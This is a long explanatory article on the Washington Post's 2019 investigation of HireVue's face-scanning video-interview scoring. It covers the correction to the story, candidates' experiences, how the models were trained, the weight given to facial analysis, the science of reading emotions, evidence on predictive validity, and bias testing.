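# The Washington Post's 2019 investigation of HireVue's face-scanning hiring algorithm

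## What the Post reported, and from whom

HireVue, a Utah company, sells employers software for interviewing job candidates by video. Drew Harwell investigated one of its products for The Washington Post in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, published on 22 October 2019. He reported that the software analyzed candidates' facial movements, word choice and tone of voice, turned these into an "employability" score, and ranked the candidates against one another. It had already assessed more than a million job seekers. Several researchers told Harwell that the method had no scientific basis. HireVue's executives said it was fairer than a human recruiter.

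The Post reissued the story on 6 November 2019 with a correction and a new paragraph. The paragraph covered a complaint that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American rights group, had filed that day with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The web address kept the October date while the page showed the November one, and people have since dated the story both ways. Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI*, a post on a linguistics blog, dates it 22 October, while EPIC's *In re HireVue*, a page on the complaint, dates it 6 November.

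### Video interviews and automated assessments

HireVue started in 2004 with the video interview, in which candidates answer an employer's questions to a computer or phone camera with no interviewer present, and recruiters watch the recording when it suits them. In 2014 the company added the automated assessment, an optional extra in which software scores the recording. In a July 2018 statement on bias, HireVue said that the video product did no AI analysis and that only some of the companies using it also bought the assessments. A candidate could easily miss the distinction, since both products involve answering questions to a camera.

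HireVue's scoring was a much smaller business than its video interviews. Harwell reported that more than 700 companies had used the video product, for nearly 12 million interviews, and that more than 100 employers, roughly one client in seven, used the assessments. There was about one assessed candidate for every twelve interviews, but the 12 million include interviews from the years before the scoring existed. A September 2019 press release is a better guide to that year. In it, HireVue put its current volume at a million interviews and over 150,000 assessments every 90 days, or about 15 percent, though some of those assessments may have been games rather than scored videos. Most people who did a HireVue interview that year were probably recorded without being scored by the algorithm. All these numbers come from the company, which would not give Harwell a full list of clients.

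A second distinction is between facial recognition and facial analysis. Facial recognition, as HireVue used the term, means identifying whose face it is, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner. Facial analysis means reading expressions or movements, such as a smile or a lowered brow, whoever the person is. In the 2018 statement HireVue denied doing facial recognition but readily admitted to what it called "expression recognition". Others used the terms more loosely. Business Insider's 2017 article *I tried the software that uses AI to scan job applicants* described the product as running on licensed facial recognition software. In a 2012 report on facial recognition technologies, FTC staff included assessing viewers' emotions among their uses, and EPIC relied on this broad definition when it accused HireVue of a false denial. HireVue and its accusers could therefore agree on what the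 software did and still disagree about whether it was facial recognition.

### The Goldman Sachs correction

The Post itself confused the two products in its first version. That October text, which the Press Herald in Maine ran through syndication, listed Hilton, Unilever and Goldman Sachs as users of the scoring system. Geek News Central's *HireVue Uses a Face-Scanning Algorithm to Decide Who to Hire* (2019), a summary from the same day, repeated all three names. In November the Post removed Goldman Sachs from the list and added a sentence explaining that the bank used HireVue's video interviews but not its computer-generated assessments. In a note at the end, the Post blamed the error on "incorrect information from Goldman Sachs".

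The correction also changes how another passage reads. Dane Holmes, then Goldman's global head of human-capital management, had written in the Harvard Business Review that the bank's roughly 50,000 interview recordings were "a treasure trove of data". Next to the claim that Goldman scored its candidates by algorithm, this seemed to describe current practice. Once the claim was removed, it described a large collection of video that the bank hoped to learn from later.

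It was an easy mistake to make, because a Business Insider headline had linked Goldman to AI scanning of applicants two years before. In a press release a week before the Post's story, HireVue (2019) also listed the bank among its leading customers without indicating which of its two products the bank had bought. The bank was still correcting the impression the following January, when Goldman Sachs (2020) quoted its head of campus recruiting, Vicki Tung, as saying that trained people reviewed every video interview and that the algorithm was a "popular myth".

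The corrected story still describes the assessments as pervasive in hospitality and finance, but it no longer names any financial firm that used them, which weakens the claim about finance. Carlyle, the private-equity firm that had just become HireVue's majority owner, told Harwell that it used the video interviews internally and would look at adding the assessments over time.

### The company and its customers

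Nearly everything in the story about how the scoring worked came from two HireVue executives: Loren Larsen, the chief technology officer, and Nathan Mondragon, the chief industrial-organizational psychologist (a specialist in workplace behavior, including hiring). Mondragon supplied the details that other writers later quoted, including that a half-hour assessment could yield up to 500,000 data points and that facial movements could make up 29 percent of a score. No outsider could have known this, but both men were defending a product. Even they could not know everything about it, since according to Harwell the company could not always tell how the system identified a "future top performer". HireVue declined to open the system to an independent audit, though Larsen said the company was exploring how one might work.

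Larsen defended the algorithm mostly by comparing it with human recruiters, who, Larsen argued, turn candidates down for their looks or their shoes and whose reasoning nobody can inspect either. This is a fair point that the critics needed to answer. Larsen also argued, less convincingly, that if 1,000 people apply for one job, 999 will be rejected with or without AI. That is true of any way of filling one job, including a lottery, so it cannot show that HireVue's way is a good one.

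Hilton had put thousands of applicants for call center, reservations and revenue-management jobs through the system, and its executives credited it with cutting average hiring time from six weeks to five days. Sarah Smart, who ran the hotel group's global recruitment, said recruiters rarely needed to look beyond the candidates the software ranked highly.

It is less clear what the Hilton figure measures, or how much of it is due to the scoring. HireVue (2025), in a brochure for hospitality employers, describes it as the time Hilton took to hire a training class. The human-resources association SHRM's article *People and Tech Work Together for Intelligent Hiring* applies it to the assessment stage. It also says the video replaced a questionnaire of more than 100 items that took over an hour, involved long waits, and was never finished by many people. Dropping that questionnaire would presumably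 have saved a good deal of time even if Hilton's recruiters had watched every video themselves.

Unilever's figures have a similar problem. Harwell reported savings of 100,000 hours of interviewing and about $1 million in recruiting costs a year. Leena Nair, the consumer-goods company's head of human resources, added that "diversity hires" had risen by about 16 percent because the system steered managers away from hiring people like themselves. According to a HireVue marketing case study, Unilever had been taking four to six months to pick 800 graduates from 250,000 applications, using paper forms, phone calls and manual assessments. It replaced these with a digital process built with several suppliers, in which HireVue's software filtered out up to 80 percent of candidates. The gains came from the whole redesign, and the published numbers don't show how much the scoring contributed. HireVue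 had already used the 16 percent figure in its 2018 statement, crediting it to one unnamed customer. Neither the statement nor the case study explained whom HireVue counted as a diversity hire or how many there had been before.

Re:work, a Chicago nonprofit that trains unemployed people for tech jobs, was a much smaller customer. It once let almost anyone into its eight-week program, and many burned out early. By 2019 every applicant took HireVue's assessment first. Shelton Banks, who ran the group, called HireVue irreplaceable for judging who was worth the effort, but Harwell reported no dropout figures for before or after the change.

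None of these employers offered evidence of how well their recruits did the job. Hours, costs and the mix of new recruits matter to a company that receives 250,000 applications, but they do not show whether the people the software favored did the job better than those it passed over would have. Hilton and Unilever could have checked how their own recruits turned out, but they had no way of knowing how the rejected applicants would have done.

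### The candidates

Harwell also spoke to roughly a dozen people who had taken the test, some of whom got the job. They said it was alienating and dehumanizing to have to impress a computer before anyone at the company would give them time, and they wondered what would happen to the video. Several other candidates had refused to take the test.

Nicolette Vartuli, a senior at the University of Connecticut studying math and economics, had read up on HireVue before applying for a job in investment banking. She used positive keywords, kept to the time limit and smiled a lot. She did not get the job, and nobody told her why. She told Harwell that she had used the word "conglomerate" once, but that perhaps she had not used enough big words or had spoken too naturally.

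Vartuli's account shows how little a rejected candidate could find out, but it cannot show that the decision to reject her was wrong. She never saw a score. Harwell did not name the bank, so a reader cannot check whether it had bought HireVue's scoring, and the Goldman correction shows that a bank could use HireVue without the scoring. Vartuli may have scored badly, or scored well and lost to someone better, or a person may have made the decision.

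Sheikh Ahmed, a 25-year-old from Queens, applied for teller jobs at several New York banks and received eight HireVue assessments, all for the same day. He worried that he would look domineering if the camera was too high or weak if it was too low. He recorded the interviews in his father's soundproof music studio, away from the family's pet finch, with the air conditioning off in case the noise hurt his score. He also varied his answers slightly between interviews, hoping that something would score well, but he saw no scores and so couldn't tell whether this helped. Some weeks later he was still waiting to hear from the banks.

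Candidates could find plenty of advice, but the people writing it didn't know the scoring rules. Online guides and videos told candidates to sit in front of a clean white wall. Someone on Reddit suggested gluing googly eyes to the webcam to make eye contact easier. Duke University's economics department published a guide with typical questions and tips ("Act natural, talk slowly!"). According to the Duke Chronicle's *Duke students tackle interviews involving artificial intelligence* (2019), the university's career counselors were coaching students on eye contact and fidgeting. HireVue said that nobody could trick the system and that candidates should do whatever felt natural.

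Luke Stark, a researcher on emotion and AI at Microsoft who was speaking in a personal capacity, called these beliefs "folk theories of algorithms". People who face a system they cannot understand, and which has power over them, work out rules for pleasing it. The rules may be wrong, Stark said, but following them restores some feeling of control. That seems right, and HireVue's secrecy made it hard for anyone to replace the folk theories with better ones. (Neither Stark's explanation nor Ahmed's story is in the Press Herald's copy. The newspaper may have cut them for length, or the Post may have added them later.)

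Emma Rasiel, an economics professor at Duke who advised students looking for work on Wall Street, saw more candidates than Vartuli or Ahmed could. She told Harwell that a growing number were excessively unsettled by the prospect of a HireVue test. She could describe their anxiety but not how the software treated them. Some of that anxiety had little to do with AI. One student told the Duke Chronicle that talking into a camera felt unnatural, which would be true even if a person watched the recording afterward.

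A much later experiment suggests that the format alone puts people off. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. The recorded interview cut the share who continued their application by 45 percentage points, or about 53 percent, while the live interview cut it by 17 points. Women were about five points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. In a separate survey experiment, people saw recorded interviews as less fair and expected more competitors to have been invited. The platform is unnamed and the applicants were not HireVue's 2019 candidates, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the dozen people in the Post's report as unusually anxious.

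Hilton's candidates apparently felt differently. SHRM reports that they gave the process a net promoter score of 84.9. The score measures how willing people are to recommend something, on a scale from −100 to 100. Neither the survey respondents nor the candidates who spoke to the Post are a fair sample of everyone who took the test. Candidates who refused the interview or gave up halfway may never have answered the survey, and a reporter looking into a controversial product may hear more from unhappy candidates.

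### The outside researchers

Besides Stark, Harwell quoted two other critics, the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who studies emotion, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the New York research institute AI Now. All three doubted that software could judge a worker from face, voice or manner. They could speak with authority about the research on emotion and how such systems tend to fail, but Harwell did not report that any of them had examined HireVue's software.

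The Post did not test the algorithm either. It relied on interviews and on public statements by HireVue and its clients. A Business Insider reporter had tried the product in 2017 by applying for a customer support job at HireVue and comparing results with eight HireVue employees who answered the same questions. But HireVue arranged that trial and supplied the data on its ideal employee. A real test would have needed, at a minimum, scores for recordings that differed in only one respect, such as the same answers given with and without a smile, and HireVue did not give candidates even their own scores.

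## How a recorded interview became a ranking

HireVue never published its scoring formula, but its staff described the method in enough detail to follow an interview from the camera to the recruiter's list. Larsen, who spoke to Harwell, had already explained the steps on the company's blog in 2018 and applied for a patent on part of the method with a colleague, Benjamin Taylor. In *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2019) used similar public material to examine HireVue and two other hiring systems used in Britain. They could not get the code, the data or the trained models, which they noted often vary with the client, so it is unclear how any one employer's version worked.

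### The questions and the recording

In 2019 the standard assessment took 30 minutes and had about half a dozen questions. Harwell reported that the employer chose the questions. Larsen (2018), in *Train, Validate, Re-train*, described a larger role for HireVue's psychologists, who analyzed the job, identified the abilities it required, and designed questions that would let candidates show them. *HireVue's Assessment Science* (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021), a company white paper published after HireVue had stopped scoring faces, included a question for measuring dependability, in which candidates described a time when other priorities had made it hard to keep a commitment.

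Video can easily produce Mondragon's figure of up to 500,000 data points. Half an hour at 30 frames a second is 54,000 frames, so nine or ten measurements per frame would be enough. Raw sound produces even more. *Performance Model Adverse Impact Correction*, a patent application by Larsen and Taylor (2017), mentions audio streams with over a million data points. An undated HireVue help page from when the company still scored faces put the number at only about 25,000, perhaps because it counted summaries instead of raw measurements. Both numbers reflect how often the software measured something, so they don't show how much it found out about the candidate.

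Problems with the recording or its transcription could spoil a score before the analysis began. HireVue warned customers on the same help page that the software might mistranscribe candidates who had a speech impediment or were not speaking their native language. Leutner and colleagues listed background noise, low volume and too few words among the causes of poor transcription, and said a person reviewed the worst cases. If the sound or picture failed on a single question, the whole interview got an "Insufficient Data Error" instead of a score.

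So Sheikh Ahmed had some reason to worry about noise from the family finch, although it was more likely to garble the transcript or stop the scoring than to lower his score directly. Poor lighting could presumably disrupt the facial measurements similarly. The most harmful recordings were probably those that the software could still score but was likely to misread.

### Words, voice and face

The software then turned the recording into features, variables that a statistical model can use. Some came from a transcript of the answers and, according to Larsen, included the candidate's choice of words and the type and meaning of the statements. HireVue told Harwell that "supportive" words might help a candidate for a call center job and "aggressive" ones might hurt. Other features came from the voice, such as its tone and speed.

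HireVue analyzed faces using facial action units, which come from the Facial Action Coding System that psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system breaks an expression down into numbered movements of particular muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, as in a frown, and action unit 12 raises the corners of the lips, as in a smile. After HireVue dropped the feature, its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening* (2021) that the software had evaluated movements like furrowing one's brow or smiling.

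An action unit records a facial movement, not its cause. A lowered brow is coded as action unit 4 whether the person is angry or trying to remember a date. A later step had to supply any link, valid or not, between that movement and being good with customers. HireVue did not explain in these documents how it reduced thousands of video frames to a usable feature, for instance by counting smiles or averaging their strength.

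HireVue denied using facial recognition, but Larsen and Taylor wrote in the patent application that their tool could use "facial recognition techniques" to pick out visual indicators. Their example was a method that fits a flexible model to the image of a face. They meant measuring a face, so the phrase doesn't prove the denial false under HireVue's own definition, though it shows that HireVue's engineers used the term as loosely as its critics did.

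### Learning from current employees

To learn which features went with good work, HireVue had people who already held the job take the same assessment. Larsen told Harwell that they covered "the entire spectrum, from high to low achievers". HireVue then matched their answers to a measure of success, such as how well they had met sales quotas or how quickly they had resolved customers' calls. In the 2018 post, Larsen also listed customer satisfaction scores and annual performance reviews, and said the training group could be job candidates instead of employees, as long as HireVue had a performance measure for each person.

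Training meant adjusting the model until its predictions came as close as possible to the real results. One way to measure closeness, which Larsen and Taylor gave in the patent application, is the sum of squared errors:

SSE = Σ (predicted performance − actual performance)²

If the model predicts 90 sales for an employee who made 100, the error is 10, which adds 10², or 100, to the total. A lower total across all employees means a better fit.

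With too few employees, a model can fit well by chance. If it had 10,000 features to choose from and none were related to performance, about 500 would still pass the usual one-in-twenty test of statistical significance. The standard protection is to test the model on people it was not trained on, which Leutner and colleagues said HireVue did. They also said that custom models worked best when many employees did similar tasks and the employer judged them consistently. The samples in their examples ranged from 380 sales representatives to 53,194 flight attendants. One of their example models drew on 13,335 features, and with that many, a few hundred employees might not be enough.

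A workforce of similar people causes a different problem, even if it is large. Annelies Goger, who studies workforce development at the Brookings Institution, told Inside Higher Ed in November 2019 that if most workers in an occupation are young white men, the system has probably learned what success looks like in young white men. Alex Engler, also of Brookings, said candidates had to share the qualities of people already doing well in the job, whether or not those qualities were useful.

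Larsen's point about low achievers partly answers this. If everyone in an office smiles a lot, smiling can't separate the good employees from the bad ones, and a properly trained model should give it no weight. But the training data also doesn't show how someone who rarely smiles would perform in that office. The model's prediction for such a candidate is a guess based on people unlike them, yet the recruiter sees the same kind of score as for anyone else.

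The measure of success may itself be poor. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined what vendors of such tests had disclosed and treated the choice of what to predict as one of the main sources of risk. Larsen and Taylor themselves gave the example of a company that assigns its minority salespeople worse sales regions. Those salespeople will sell less, and a model trained on sales will give lower scores to people like them. Call speed can also mislead, since an agent may finish calls quickly by getting rid of customers. An annual review is a manager's opinion, so using it brings back some of the human judgment that HireVue promised to remove.

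Larsen and Taylor also suggested that companies without performance data could train on whether past candidates had received an offer. A model built that way predicts whom the company's recruiters would have picked. HireVue said in its 2018 statement that its product did not predict the opinion of hiring managers, and a patent application only describes what a system might do. But the flight attendant model in the 2021 white paper had "hiring outcomes" as its target, so at least one later HireVue model seems to have worked roughly this way.

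To address bias, HireVue compared the scores of different groups before it used a model. In *Hirevue Assessments and Preventing Algorithmic Bias*, his other post of June 2018, Larsen imagined a company whose best technical support staff tended to speak slowly. If slow speech were also more common among men, the model would favor men even without data on candidates' sex. HireVue would then remove speaking speed from the model, retrain it and test it again.

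The patent application offered a second remedy, for cases where one group dominates the training data. With 900 men and 100 women, errors in the men's predictions make up most of the total, so training mainly improves the predictions for men. The inventors, Larsen and Taylor, proposed averaging the errors within each group and then adding the averages, which gives both groups the same influence. HireVue obtained the patent on 8 October 2019, two weeks before the Post's story. Neither remedy corrects a bad measure of success, such as sales figures from unequal regions.

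### From the score to the recruiter

Once the model was ready, the software put each new candidate's recording through the same steps and produced a report card. Harwell listed "willingness to learn", "conscientiousness & responsibility" and "personal stability" among the ratings. The last meant coping with "irritable customers or co-workers". The system then sorted candidates into high, medium and low tiers by "likelihood of success".

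It isn't obvious how a model trained on sales figures could also rate someone's willingness to learn. Leutner and colleagues reported that, for ratings of this kind, HireVue trained the software to reproduce human evaluators' scores for interview answers, which is probably the explanation, at least for 2021. If HireVue already did this in 2019, those ratings were imitations of human judgment. That fits poorly with Mondragon's complaint to Harwell that people "inject their subjectivity into the evaluations", although trained evaluators using a common scale are likely to be more consistent than a hurried recruiter.

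The ranking also depended on who else applied. HireVue said on a help page for the later version, which scored only language and games, that the score was a percentile, so 75 meant that an interview had scored higher than 75 percent of the others. The Post described candidates being ranked against one another, which suggests that the 2019 version worked similarly. If so, the same answers could put someone in the top tier one month and the middle tier the next.

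Employers could still pursue people in the bottom tier, but several told Harwell that they mostly looked at the ones the system ranked highly, as Hilton's recruiters did. Recruiters made the final choice among the top candidates after more interviews, which is why Larsen had called it a misconception that a machine decides who gets hired. But the software had usually ruled out Hilton applicants in the bottom tier before those interviews.

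On the later help page, HireVue advised customers to review the top tier first, then the middle, then the bottom. It acknowledged that good employees could also appear in the lower tiers, though less often. A recruiter with thousands of applicants may never reach those tiers. In another version of its guidance, HireVue addressed recruiters' disagreements with scores by saying that its model predicted better than human evaluators, which gave recruiters little encouragement to overrule it.

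### How much the face counted

HireVue's published figures for how much the face mattered look contradictory. The latest are in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), a Fortune article in which Zuloaga and the chief executive, Kevin Parker, explained how useful facial analysis had been.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 29 percent | Mondragon, to Harwell | Facial action units' share of a person's score |
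| 10 to 30 percent | HireVue, according to EPIC | Facial expressions' share of a person's score |
| "A very small percentage" | HireVue, in its 2018 statement | Expressions' share of the characteristics reviewed |
| About 0.25 percent in most cases, 4 percent in jobs with much customer contact | Zuloaga, to Kahn | Nonverbal data's contribution to predictive power |

Mondragon's 29 percent falls inside EPIC's range, and "can" suggests that it was near the top of what a model might use. HireVue's 2018 statement concerns the number of inputs, not their weight. On an exam with fifty questions, a single essay is only 2 percent of the questions but may be worth 30 percent of the marks.

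An input's weight in the score is also different from how useful it is for prediction. In an invented example, a model gives words and voice a weight of 0.71 and the face 0.29. Candidate A scores 80 for words and voice and 40 for the face, while Candidate B scores 72 and 70.

- A: 0.71 × 80 + 0.29 × 40 = 68.4
- B: 0.71 × 72 + 0.29 × 70 = 71.4

Candidate A scored higher on words and voice, but candidate B ranks higher because of the facial score. That score changes the order even if the face predicts nothing about job performance. A well-trained model shouldn't give a useless feature that much weight, but one trained on too few employees might.

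A feature can also have a large weight and add little for the more innocent reason that it overlaps with other features. Zuloaga told SHRM that people's words and facial expressions often "align closely". If cheerful people both smile and use friendly words, a model can use either, and removing the smiles loses little because the words carry most of the same information.

A rough calculation shows the limits of this explanation. Assume that the scores for the face and for everything else are on the same scale, that the weights are the best-fitting ones, and that "predictive power" means the share of the differences in performance that the model explains. If the face had a weight of 29 percent and the two scores were unrelated, dropping the face would reduce that power by about 14 percent. If the scores had a correlation of 0.76, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the loss would be about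 4 percent, which is Zuloaga's figure for jobs with much customer contact. For a loss of only 0.25 percent, the correlation would have to be above 0.98, which is hard to believe of a face and a transcript. So if Zuloaga's numbers are right, most models probably gave the face much less than 29 percent, and Mondragon was describing the kind of job where it mattered most.

The figures may also describe different years. Parker told SHRM that the visual part had contributed less over time, which HireVue attributed to better analysis of language. Zuloaga's figures covered nonverbal data, which may include the voice as well as the face. If so, the face alone contributed even less.

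HireVue supplied all of these numbers, and each suited its interests at the time. In 2019 it was selling a system that it said could pick up clues a recruiter would miss. By 2021 it had given up facial analysis and had reason to say that little was lost. Kahn's article does not define predictive power, so the calculation above may rest on the wrong measure. Zuloaga may have meant something like the shares that Leutner and colleagues reported, in which emotion words contributed 0.2 percent of a model's "performance" and pronouns 2 percent.

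Even so, the low figures are a weak defense of what HireVue was doing in 2019. They make it less likely that the face dominated most scores, as the Post's headline might have led readers to suppose. But they also mean that the company was moving some candidates up and down the list because of their expressions, while barely improving its predictions. Outsiders can't work out how many candidates were affected. Parker said that HireVue had thousands of customized models and that publishing them would not be helpful, because they were not interchangeable. An average across those models would not have told Ahmed how much his face affected his score at any of the banks.

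## Whether a face or voice can show who will do a job well

Barrett distrusted HireVue's scores because she doubted that software could tell what an expression means. Whittaker and Stark doubted that the scores predicted good work, and worried about whom the scores would exclude. These objections require separate evidence, because software could predict sales even if it misread every emotion, and software that predicted sales well could still shut out disabled candidates.

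### What an expression reveals

Barrett gave Harwell the example of a scowl. A computer might detect a furrowed brow and classify the candidate as someone who angers easily, which would count against a sales associate. But people also scowl "when they have gas", or when they are concentrating or confused.

She had recently led a review of the research, which Harwell put at more than 1,000 papers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), a press release about it from July, already mentioned companies that were tracking job applicants' faces. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, looked at anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and asked how safely an observer can infer the emotion from the face. They set four conditions:

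- Reliability: angry people usually scowl.
- Specificity: people who are not angry rarely scowl.
- Generalizability: the pattern holds across studies and populations.
- Validity: independent evidence confirms that the person really is angry.

The evidence that people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion was weak. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, they did so in an average of 22 percent of emotional episodes, with figures for single emotions ranging from 11 to 35 percent. Barrett and colleagues counted 70 percent or more as strong evidence. Few studies had recorded how often people make the face without feeling the emotion, so specificity was mostly unknown.

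That gap matters for software that infers emotion from the face. Suppose a candidate is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments from job interviews. If candidates scowl in 22 percent of the angry moments and just 5 percent of the other 900, there will be 22 angry scowls and 45 others, so only about a third of the scowls will occur when the candidate is angry.

People still believe that faces are easy to read partly because of how researchers have tested the idea. People tend to agree with one another when they match a posed face to a short list of emotion words. But Barrett and colleagues noted that people given other options often call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Neither is a bad quality in someone answering a hard interview question.

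Alan Cowen and three colleagues were less doubtful. In an article accompanying *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they argued that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body together, and that machine learning could help map them. But they agreed that expressions vary with culture and situation, so their view gives little support to interpreting a scowl by itself.

Larsen replied that "most AI researchers have a limited understanding" of the psychology of workers, an odd answer to a critic who studies emotion. Larsen also said HireVue had trained its algorithms on facial movements from people in many countries and cultures. Varied data should help software detect a smile on different faces but would not show what the smile meant.

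HireVue could have given a better reply by pointing out that its custom models linked features directly to job performance, so they did not need to identify emotions. If reservation agents who smile more also sell more rooms, smiling predicts sales whether or not the agents are happy. Barrett's team did not examine job performance, so their review can't show that HireVue's scores were useless.

The review does count against some of HireVue's claims about its software. According to Harwell, the system used facial movements to judge how excited someone seemed about a task, or how they would behave around angry customers. The first judgment concerns emotion and the second character. Whether a smile predicts room sales is a different kind of question that only sales data can answer.

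### Whether the scores predicted performance

Whittaker called the method "pseudoscience". Stark used the phrase "charisma of numbers" to describe how such systems produce convincing figures without scientific support, which employers then trust too much. Larsen said that the science supported HireVue and compared the improvement in hiring to the improvement in medicine. Doctors expect published trials, but Harwell's story contains no figure for how well the scores matched people's later job performance.

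HireVue gave some figures in the 2021 white paper by Leutner and colleagues, who reported predictive validity, or how closely the scores matched an outcome, as a correlation.

| Job | Outcome | Initial sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality reservation sales | Sales | 404 | 0.25 |
| Retail sales associates | Still employed after a year | 696 | 0.29 |
| Drivers | Safety behavior | 710 | 0.34 |
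| Tutors | Clients' ratings | 6,345 | 0.35 |
| Technology sales representatives | Sales | 380 | 0.42 |
| Flight attendants | Hiring outcomes | 53,194 | 0.49 |

The correlation is highest for flight attendants, but their model predicted hiring decisions rather than any outcome on the job. It is lowest for reservation sales. Hilton used the system for this kind of work, though the white paper does not name the employer.

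A correlation of 0.35 is useful but modest. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a candidate from the top half of the scores has about a 61 percent chance of being an above-average performer, versus 50 percent for a candidate picked at random. That could help a lot when a company hires thousands of people, though it would still misjudge many of them. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because employers can usually measure the performance of only the people they hired, and leaving out low scorers tends to shrink a correlation. But HireVue chose which examples to print, so the printed figures may be higher than its typical results.

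Richard Landers, an outside psychologist who specializes in new technology for employee selection, saw more of the evidence when HireVue retained him to audit its methods. HireVue (2020) released an executive summary of the findings. Landers spent 18 hours in meetings and reading, collected 983 pages of documents, and took the video assessment and the games. HireVue reported to him an average correlation of 0.47 across 20 studies with 83,569 people. Landers objected that labels such as "job performance" and "turnover" did not describe the outcomes in enough depth. If the flight attendant study was among the 20, it supplied nearly two-thirds of those people, and the impressive average reflects who got hired more than who did well.

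Landers also described a before-and-after comparison at a cosmetics retailer. After the company adopted HireVue, average sales per transaction rose by 0.18 standard deviations and units sold rose by 0.24. But the second group of employees worked two years later in a stronger economy, and the study did not account for that.

Some of his evidence does answer the complaint, which Harwell attributed to AI researchers, that the scoring was "arbitrary number-crunching". In 181,610 cases, HireVue could compare a candidate's scores on two occasions, and they correlated at 0.72 on average. Arbitrary scores would not correlate that strongly, although consistent scores can still be wrong. Landers, a qualified reviewer, concluded that HireVue's claims were "generally justified by the body of evidence", but cautioned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information HireVue had given him.

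None of this is evidence for scoring faces, because the models in the 2021 white paper used the words of the interview, and language software had improved since 2019. Evidence for scoring faces would have to show incremental validity, meaning that adding facial data to the words improves the prediction. Zuloaga gave Kahn very low figures for this improvement, and wrote in *Industry leadership* (2021), a post on the company's blog, that for most jobs visual analysis had "far less correlation to job performance" than the other elements. That is a weaker claim than saying it had none, but it comes from a company that had sold the feature for years.

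Academic studies have mostly tested whether software can predict other people's impressions of applicants, which is easier than predicting job performance. *Hire Me* (2014), a study from the Swiss university EPFL, used recordings of real face-to-face interviews for a marketing job. In its best-known result, a model explained 36.2 percent of the variance in "hirability" ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.6. The ratings were impressions of the applicants, not measures of how they later performed. The most useful cues were the applicant's voice and the interviewer's visible behavior, perhaps because interviewers show when they like someone. HireVue's software could not use the second cue because its recordings have no interviewer.

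*Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020) compared automated scores from recorded interviews with employers' judgments at three companies in India and China. At two of them, staff interviewed the applicants separately, and the software's score for positive emotion correlated with their decisions at only 0.10 and 0.12, too weakly to rule out chance. At the third, staff rated the same videos as the software, and the correlation rose to 0.45. It seems that people and software can agree about who looks cheerful on a video, but that this is little help in predicting how the next interview will go. The researchers did not examine job performance, which they left for future work.

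Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, trained models to score personality from the words, voices and nonverbal behavior in 1,073 mock interviews. In its *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s 2022 Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, reported some validity for models trained on observers' ratings of personality. The interviews were not for real jobs, so the study could not follow the participants into work.

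In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues mentioned "a dearth of published empirical research" on scoring models for interviews. Four of the paper's five authors worked for HireVue. "Pseudoscience" seems too harsh for the scoring of words, for which HireVue had some evidence, mostly its own. The term is more accurate for the scoring of faces, where even the company's results were poor.

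In December 2019 Whittaker's institute, AI Now, called on regulators to ban the use of emotion-reading software in important decisions about people's lives and opportunities. The evidence on expressions and on incremental validity supports keeping such software out of hiring, but it does not settle what to do about software that scores a transcript.

### Whether the scoring discriminated

Whittaker also called the system "a license to discriminate". American employers and regulators often start with the four-fifths rule, a rough test for adverse impact. Under the rule, each group's pass rate at a selection step should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 of 200 men pass an assessment, a rate of 50 percent, and 35 of 100 women pass, a rate of 35 percent. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, which suggests adverse impact because it is below 80 percent. At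 least 40 women would have had to pass to meet the rule.

Larsen said that HireVue tested for such gaps and that human recruiters were worse. There is good evidence against human recruiters. *Objective and bias-free measures of candidate motivation during job applications* summarizes research in which interviewers often disagreed with one another and favored young, white, attractive men. It also notes that structured interviews and training somewhat reduce these problems, so HireVue should have to do better than a well-run interview, not just better than a biased recruiter. Some of its models also learned from human ratings and could have picked up the raters' prejudices.

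When HireVue tested one assessment in the 2021 white paper, 52.2 percent of Black candidates passed, 50.7 percent of Hispanic candidates, 47.9 percent of white candidates and 47.2 percent of Asian candidates. The lowest pass rate is 0.90 times the highest, well above the threshold.

However, groups with similar pass rates can differ more near the top of the list. Landers reported that HireVue checked its interview algorithms with the cutoff at the 34th percentile, so that about two-thirds of candidates passed. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with one group's average 0.3 standard deviations lower. If 66 percent of the higher group pass, so do about 54 percent of the lower group, and the ratio of 0.82 satisfies the rule. If a recruiter raises the cutoff so that only 10 percent of the higher group pass, fewer than 6 percent of the lower group do, and the ratio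 falls to 0.57. Harwell found that several employers concentrated on the top of the list. HireVue also looked at average scores and rankings, but it used them to choose between models that had already passed the main test.

The best-known outside review is by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, a pre-built assessment for students and others early in their careers. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments that Larsen described to Harwell.

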